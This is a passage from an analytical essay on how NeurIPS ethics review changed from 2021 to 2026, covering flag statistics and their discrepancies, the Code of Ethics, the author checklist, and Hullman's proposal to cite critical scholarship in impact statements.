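Most of the recommendations were mild. Ethics reviewers suggested adding something to the paper in two thirds of their reviews, and taking something out in only 6%. One reviewer recommended removing experiments that predicted whether people were attractive. Another asked a team to stop using the Tiny Images dataset. The team agreed and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier published paper had.

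Ethics reviewers disagreed about how far to hold authors responsible for practices common in their field. One thought that authors who used JFT-300M, a large image dataset, shouldn't bear sole responsibility for a dataset that was already well established. Another was unimpressed when authors defended a method that needed a lot of data by saying that every other approach was just as bad. The more lenient view is fairer to individual authors, but if every ethics reviewer took it, peer review could never change a common practice.

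Whenever authors replied to these reviews, they were open to at least some of the suggestions. In most cases this was only a promise, because NeurIPS checked the changes before publication only when acceptance was conditional. The sample is also favourable, because NeurIPS published the reviews of a rejected paper only if its authors opted in, and the ethics reviews of 215 rejected papers stayed private. Authors had replied to 58% of the public ethics reviews but only 31% of all ethics reviews, which suggests that the private exchanges were less constructive, or at least shorter.

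### Was 2021 a softening?

In 2021, authors could leave out the discussion of impacts without risking rejection for that alone, and about two thirds of the accepted papers apparently did. Authors could still face some pressure to include it, since a few ethics reviewers criticised papers for saying nothing about negative effects.

Ethics review expanded in 2021, so "softening" is a misleading description of that part of the process. About 250 papers received at least one ethics review that year, compared with thirteen in the more selective pilot of 2020. The power to reject a paper on ethical grounds was the same in both years.

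NeurIPS did use that power more gently in 2021. It rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020 and only one from the main track in 2021, even though far more papers went through ethics review. Bengio and colleagues described their process as "educational, not prohibitive", and a deliberate preference for repairing papers over rejecting them would explain the drop. But the numbers are so small that a few unusually bad submissions in 2020 could also explain it.

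## How have later chairs changed the process since 2022?

Stephanie Hyland and Emanuel Moss, the 2026 chairs, ran an ethics review with the same basic structure as the one in 2021. But their predecessors had changed many of the details since 2022, including the standard papers have to meet and how reviewers report problems.

### How ethics review worked in 2026

An ethics review usually begins when a reviewer or area chair flags a paper for a potential violation of the Code of Ethics. The review form in NeurIPS's handbook has one box for no or very minor concerns, one for a clear major concern, and eight for areas where the reviewer wants an expert's opinion, such as privacy, environmental impact or human rights. Ticking one of those eight sends the paper to ethics reviewers. Each ethics reviewer took up to five papers.

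NeurIPS set out the ethics reviewers' job in its *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). Reviewers have to determine whether a flagged ethical problem exists, look for problems that nobody flagged, and judge whether the authors have done enough about them, though authors don't have to eliminate every risk. Reviewers can also recommend changes for the revised version, and NeurIPS asked them to consider whether a concern depends on cultural context.

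In the NeurIPS call for ethics reviewers, Hyland and Moss wrote that the program committee rejects a paper on ethical grounds only in rare cases where it has "grossly violated" the Code. When papers were rejected for this reason in earlier years, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

This is hard to reconcile with the review form, where NeurIPS tells reviewers that a flag means the concern, if true, would justify rejection. A reviewer who took that literally would flag very few papers and would not report the missing consent details and sparse documentation that ethics reviewers often deal with.

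Reviewers take clear problems straight to the area chair, including a failure to discuss dual use (the harmful uses of a method that also has legitimate ones). The committee can then ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to try another conference. NeurIPS may therefore reject some papers partly on ethical grounds without counting them in the ethics review statistics.

NeurIPS doesn't publicly label a paper as flagged. Authors and ordinary reviewers can read the ethics reviews but can't see who wrote them. Ethics reviews become public only if the paper is accepted and its authors choose to publish them, whereas ordinary reviews of accepted papers always become public. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024) had announced the same rules in their own call for ethics reviewers. The rules protect authors from embarrassment over a mistaken flag, but they also prevent outsiders from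 studying ethics reviews as thoroughly as Liu and colleagues did for 2021.

Hyland and Moss described ethics review as neither disciplinary nor punitive, but NeurIPS can punish violations of the Code separately. In the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate at any time, even after publication. Penalties can include revoking a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions. NeurIPS mentions only rejection on its page for the Code, so it probably added the tougher penalties later.

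### Unexplained flags in 2022

The 2022 chairs invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers, and 128 agreed. They also published a list of withdrawn datasets so that authors and reviewers could check for them. In 2021, the chairs had searched for these datasets themselves, late in the process.

Luccioni and colleagues reported that reviewers flagged 419 papers in the main track. For 115 of these, the reviewers named no type of problem, so the organisers had to check them by hand, and 103 turned out to have no apparent ethical issue. At least about a quarter of the main-track flags were therefore false alarms. The share could be much higher, because Luccioni and colleagues didn't report how many of the other 304 papers had a real problem.

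Reviewers complained that they could explain a flag only by choosing a category, and some suggested a compulsory comment box. People also asked whether a technically sound paper could get rejected for an ethical problem alone, even though NeurIPS had allowed this since 2020. In *Ethics Review*, their notice for an open discussion at that year's conference, Raji, Isaac and colleagues still listed the role of ethics review among the unanswered questions.

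In the Datasets and Benchmarks track, reviewers flagged 81 papers, and the ethics review confirmed problems in 31 of them. The chairs classed two as minor, 25 as serious and four as severe. Common concerns included consent, anonymity and data scraped from the web. Ethics reviewers often asked for better documentation of how authors had collected their data and who had overseen the work.

Some of the disputes concerned institutional review boards (IRBs), which vet research on people. The chairs didn't require IRB approval, because access to a board varies greatly by country and they didn't want to burden authors with rigid procedures.

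The later Code of Ethics requires authors to follow their institution's process if it has one, and otherwise allows them to arrange something equivalent, such as a review by their peers. This seems a reasonable compromise, although peers will often be less independent than a board.

### What the Code of Ethics added

The 2022 chairs released a first draft of the Code, and NeurIPS adopted it in April 2023. Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, who chaired the committee behind it, said the adopted text was an initial version that they expected to update as the technology changed and people sent comments.

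The Code has three main parts:

- **Harm from the research process.** Authors must pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum hourly rate. If they build a dataset from real people's data, they should get explicit consent or explain why they couldn't. They shouldn't use withdrawn datasets except to audit or criticise them.
- **Harm to society.** Authors should consider safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias.
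- **Ways to reduce harm.** Authors should document and license their data and models, store personal data securely, and restrict access to models with a high risk of misuse.

Much of this is advice, but there are a few bans. NeurIPS doesn't accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule is narrow, since a general method for tracking people could make a weapon more lethal without that being its main goal. NeurIPS also prohibits circulating work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity. That is hard to apply at an international conference because, as NeurIPS noted in its 2023 reviewer guidelines, something illegal in one country may be legal in another.

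The Code of Ethics is separate from the NeurIPS Code of Conduct, which covers professional behaviour and research integrity, including plagiarism and fraud. An author who underpaid crowdworkers, for example, would break the Code of Ethics.

NeurIPS took a while to apply this distinction to flags. The 2021 chairs had already called it a mistake to list plagiarism as an ethical issue, but reviewers still flagged 56 main-track papers for research integrity in 2022 and 63 in 2023. By 2024, research integrity was no longer on the list of risks that ethics reviewers assess.

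### Did lower flag rates in 2023 mean better ethics?

In 2023 reviewers flagged 502 of 13,321 submissions, or 3.8%. That year's chairs, Jiahao Chen, Lester Mackey and Cherie Poland, reported the figures in a post for NeurIPS and put the 2022 rate at 4.4%. They were especially pleased that reviewers had flagged fewer papers in the Datasets and Benchmarks track, even though submissions had more than doubled. They took this as a sign that researchers were treating ethics more seriously.

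But their totals for 2022 differ from those that the 2022 chairs had published:

| | Main track | Datasets and Benchmarks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 flags, as reported in 2022 | 419 (4.0%) | 81 (18.1%) | 500 (4.6%) |
| 2022 flags, as reported in 2023 | 362 (3.5%) | 112 (25.1%) | 474 (4.4%) |
| 2023 flags | 395 (3.2%) | 107 (11.0%) | 502 (3.8%) |

The percentages in the top row use the submission totals from the 2023 post. Neither group of chairs explained the discrepancy, though the 2023 chairs labelled their statistics preliminary. The rates fell under both sets of figures. But if the original figures are right, the number of flagged Datasets and Benchmarks papers rose from 81 to 107. If the later figures are right, the main track's fall is small enough to be due to chance.

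The form also changed in 2023, requiring main-track reviewers who flagged a paper to name at least one area of concern, which probably discouraged careless flags. By the 2023 chairs' count, 80 of the main-track papers flagged in 2022 had no area named. Without those 80, the main-track rate would have risen from 2.7% in 2022 to 3.2% in 2023. This comparison isn't quite fair either, because some of the 2022 reviewers would have named an area if they'd had to. Still, the new form could account for the whole fall in the main-track rate.

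The fall in the Datasets and Benchmarks track is too large to be chance. Authors there may well have become more careful, but the track had also doubled in size, so the mix of papers may have changed. The chairs didn't report how many of the 107 flagged papers had a real problem.

The chairs also reported that main-track reviewers had flagged discrimination, bias and fairness at nearly triple the 2022 rate. They appear to have calculated the 2023 percentages by dividing by 362, the number of papers flagged in 2022, instead of 395. The last column of this table corrects the error:

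| Area flagged (main track) | 2022 | 2023 | 2023, as published | 2023, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 47 (13.0%) | 122 | 33.7% | 30.9% |
| Privacy and security | 63 (17.4%) | 91 | 25.1% | 23.0% |
| Data and algorithm evaluation | 35 (9.7%) | 83 | 22.9% | 21.0% |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 47 (13.0%) | 76 | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Research integrity | 56 (15.5%) | 63 | 17.4% | 15.9% |
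| Responsible research practice | 30 (8.3%) | 61 | 16.9% | 15.4% |
| Failure to comply with the Code of Ethics | New in 2023 | 53 | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Legal compliance | 17 (4.7%) | 39 | 10.8% | 9.9% |

After the correction, the rate for discrimination was about 2.4 times the 2022 rate, which still overstates the change. Reviewers named these areas 295 times in 2022 and 588 times in 2023, although the number of flagged papers rose by only 9%. The count for almost every area was likely to go up once reviewers had to name an area.

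Each area's share of all the areas named, excluding the new Code of Ethics option, is a more informative measure. Discrimination's share rose from 16% to 23%, so reviewers probably did become more concerned about it. Legal compliance rose only from 6% to 7%, and responsible research practice from 10% to 11%, even though the chairs had reported that both doubled.

### What NeurIPS has published since

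The flag rate rose in 2024, after falling the year before. NeurIPS (2024) reported in a fact sheet that reviewers flagged 958 of 17,491 submissions, or 5.5%, but didn't explain the rise. Researchers' ethics are unlikely to have declined that much in a year, so reviewers may have become readier to flag papers, or the subjects of the papers may have changed. The earlier fall, likewise, doesn't necessarily mean that researchers were taking ethics more seriously.

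The increase must have strained the ethics reviewers. There were 377 in 2024, slightly fewer than the 396 people who had responded to the call for ethics reviewers in 2023. If every flagged paper had received two ethics reviews, which was the aim in 2021, each reviewer would have had about five papers, the most that NeurIPS asked anyone to take.

NeurIPS (2025) listed 641 ethics reviewers for 2025, when it received 21,575 submissions, but didn't report how many papers were flagged for ethics review. As of 5 December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published any ethics review statistics for 2026.

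### What authors have to answer now

Authors still don't have to write a broader impact section. The tenth of the 16 questions on the 2026 checklist is whether, if appropriate for the paper, they discussed "potential negative societal impacts" of their work. As in 2021, answering "no" or "n/a" generally isn't grounds for rejection. But NeurIPS rejects a paper without review if the checklist is missing, so authors who leave out the discussion have to say so.

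NeurIPS now gives authors more help in deciding which harms to mention. They should point out a harm if their work leads directly to it. Someone who improves the quality of generative models might mention deepfakes, but someone who designs a general algorithm for optimising neural networks needn't mention that it could help people train deepfake models faster. This helps researchers working on general-purpose methods, who had the most trouble predicting consequences in 2020.

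NeurIPS hasn't always told reviewers the same thing as authors. In its 2023 guidelines, it told reviewers that it expected submissions to discuss potential negative impacts and would also evaluate them on the depth of their ethical reflection. An author who answered "n/a" in good faith could have had a reviewer who thought the discussion was required.

Discussions of impact in the body of a main-track paper still count toward the page limit. NeurIPS (2026) explicitly allows authors in that year's evaluations and datasets track to put a broader impact section in an appendix.

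### Hullman's proposal to cite the critics

Jessica Hullman's 2024 *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* criticised how machine-learning conferences asked about impacts. ICML, another large conference, had recently introduced a compulsory statement and offered stock text for authors with little to say. The text mentioned "many potential societal consequences", none of which needed highlighting. Hullman joked that authors would have thought this anyway.

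Hullman's more serious complaint was that authors have little reason to be frank about harm and can't tell how reviewers will use what they write. Many also lack the training to analyse social questions, and they often write the statement too late to change the project. Many of the NeurIPS statements that Hullman studied with Priyanka Nanayakkara mentioned privacy or fairness without engaging with any research on the topic.

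Hullman proposed moving the discussion into the related-work section, where authors already explain how their paper fits with earlier research. They would cite critical scholarship on the technology and add their own views only where the experts had left a gap. Authors know how to write this kind of section and what to expect if they leave out an important citation. Some write it early, while they can still change direction.

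Nanayakkara, who read a draft, pointed out that impact statements are based on the idea that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone deploys their work. Hullman saw some truth in this, but thought it contradictory to say that understanding the consequences takes careful reflection and also that people who have never considered them will describe them well.

One commenter on the post predicted that authors would search for any critical paper at the deadline and copy the same few citations from each other, however outdated. The objection is strong because some authors had already responded to the 2020 rule with perfunctory statements. It's strongest for new methods, which may have no critical literature to cite. Hullman replied that authors could presumably still opt out for low-risk papers.

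The same commenter doubted that impact statements had any effect, and suggested testing this by letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit them. Hullman also doubted that the exercise was useful, but expected the requirements to stay and wanted to make them less painful. NeurIPS hasn't adopted the proposal as a rule. Its 2026 authors can discuss impacts in the related-work section, but they don't have to cite critics.
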